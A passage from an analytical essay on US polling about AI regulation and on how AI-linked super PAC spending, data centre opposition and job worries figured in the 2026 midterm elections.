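| Axios, 2025 | slow even if breakthroughs come later, or fast even with mistakes | 77% | 23% | none reported |
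| Transformer, 2025 | approval before release, or regulation of users only | 73% | 7% | 20% |

The wording therefore mainly affects how to interpret the results. The Gallup majority knowingly accepted some delay, while the Declaration's majority may not have. Even Gallup left the length of the delay vague, since "more slowly" could mean two weeks or ten years, and respondents didn't have to consider a particular benefit arriving late. Pollsters could ask a harder question: would people wait three extra months for a model that might help their doctor, so that it could be tested for whether it could help a terrorist? They could then report the answers of daily AI users separately.

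Labels also affect survey results. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 7% chose an option called "no regulation", though the option resembles Andreessen Horowitz's preference for regulating use. The firm would reasonably object to that label. A fairer description would probably have won the option more support, but it was far behind.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025, and found them receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still supported all five domestic AI regulation proposals that Congress was considering. Program director Steven Kull said that people are wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". This is more persuasive than agreement with a slogan because respondents supported the proposals even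 though they took the main objection seriously.

These results do not show support for any particular law. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so the 97% who thought AI safety should be subject to some rules include people who would be content with a published safety plan. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, allowing more than one answer, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves.

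The surveys also allow a rough check on Bores's guess that 10% of Americans want to let AI rip, 10% want to put it back in the bottle and 80% want its benefits with a say over it. His first number looks about right, since between 7% and 12% of respondents favored speed on most of these questions. The second is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults, far more than 10%, supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. But nearly three-quarters in the same survey supported slow, heavily regulated development. More than a third must have endorsed both, although a pause would stop that development. Many people seem to agree with any cautious proposal in a survey, so majority support for a pause is poor evidence that those supporters would give up the next version of their chatbot.

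### What the campaign groups bought

Candidates and donors in an election have to choose what to emphasise, unlike people answering a survey, and the two AI networks spent heavily in 2026 to influence that choice. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Amodei gave its rival, Public First, $1 million, separate from Anthropic's larger gift, which cannot be spent on elections. Both networks had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so neither treated AI as a partisan issue.

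Estimates of total spending vary with what the trackers count. Stan gives $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the "pro-innovation" side and $44.4 million from safety groups and what Gage calls AI populists. By that count, those asking for rules outspent their opponents.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. Because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, voters could reject Bores without rejecting his mix of enthusiasm for AI and demands for oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

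The networks then became much more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge suggests the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but backing a candidate who is sure to win also earns goodwill in the next Congress, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

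Leading the Future made only one large investment in a competitive race that autumn, spending $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Andrews's ads portrayed Graham as the president's puppet, more interested in promoting a data centre than in lowering the cost of living. A voter could have responded to any of those complaints without having an opinion about testing frontier models.

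Other campaigns used AI in the same mixed way. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its messages for almost half of the key contested races, often to attack Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. A super PAC allied with Trump attacked Democrats over their own links to data centres. Most of these ads were about money, but one in Montana was about frontier safety and featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

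### Two readings of November

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, but that the election will determine what happens to AI. Hashim expects a federal law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models within months, though President Trump would have to sign it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale thinks many factors produced the result, but that AI stood out as a newly prominent issue. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas on, among other things, how companies test their models before release.

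These accounts differ mainly in emphasis, and neither treats the result as a referendum on AI. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who proposed a federal AI bill with Jay Obernolte in June, goes further in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), arguing that voters backed guardrails on AI. The surveys support her claim that voters want guardrails, but this doesn't show that they chose Democrats to get them.

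Poll results seem to differ widely on how much AI mattered in the election. Hashim and colleagues cite a New York Times/Siena survey in which under 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, and a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who put AI last, at 1%, in a survey after the election. But Gage reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) uses exit polls to argue that data centres were a top issue.

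Both sets of numbers can be right because the questions were different. Someone who votes mainly on the cost of living can name the economy as the most important issue and also call data centres a major factor, especially if they blame one for their electricity bill. The first question measures voters' top priority, while the second measures whether they consider an issue important once a pollster mentions it. The exit poll also grouped AI with data centres, so its results can't separate fear of dangerous AI models from dislike of data centres.

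A small group of voters can still matter if they care enough. Carson, the head of Public First, told Hashim and colleagues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Suppose 1% of voters choose a candidate based on AI alone and would otherwise have split evenly. If 80% of them back the same candidate, the margin moves by 0.6 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, but it could hardly produce a sweep of both houses.

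Party affiliation makes it even harder to attribute the result to AI. Most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to Stan's account of a tally of the closest races. If voters had been rewarding support for safety, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than the others. Newsweek calculated that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to accelerating AI, but that figure means little without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Democrats also won in Kansas and Texas, where they had long been considered unable to win, so Graham might well have lost even without Leading the Future's involvement.

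Voters also did not clearly prefer the Democrats on this issue, and a person who cared only about AI oversight had no obvious party to vote for. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll on whom voters trusted to handle AI. In the AP-NORC survey later that month, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

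### Safety, jobs, data centres and children

The only votes in 2026 that isolated one AI question were about data centres. The side opposing their development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, a remarkable record even though opponents had most reason to organise such votes where they expected to win. But these results are poor evidence about safety oversight, because a data centre makes as much noise and uses as much power whether or not its models have passed safety tests. Someone can also use a chatbot every day and still not want to live next to a data centre.

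Opposing data centres helped the Democrats more than demanding safety could have. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had included hard-line stances against data centres in their platforms. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but on safety and regulation the parties' averages were close. Replacing a typical Republican with a typical Democrat would therefore change Congress's view of data centres much more than its view of safety tests.

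Voters can hold an opinion sincerely and still vote with their party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted Republican. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but only 18% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI policy.

Fear for jobs is a separate grievance. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks" running on the interstate around the clock. A safety test would not help him, because a self-driving truck that never crashes is more likely to take his job than one that does. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, wants AI companies regulated and complained in the same article that the government was letting them do whatever they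 want. Theusch might vote for the same candidate as Stewart, even though he may mainly want to keep his job.

WilmerHale found candidates of both parties campaigning on three AI concerns: jobs, utility bills and children's safety. Only children's safety has much to do with safety testing, since testers can check before release whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. But those tests look for different dangers from the ones that worry Amodei and Bengio, and a law could require one set of tests without the other. None of the three concerns requires believing that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

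Many voters may not have separated these concerns. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the panel Mills covered that people "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". He said they felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Congress could respond to that feeling by stopping data centre construction without having any frontier model tested, and even the strictest testing law would not relieve Theusch's worry about his job.
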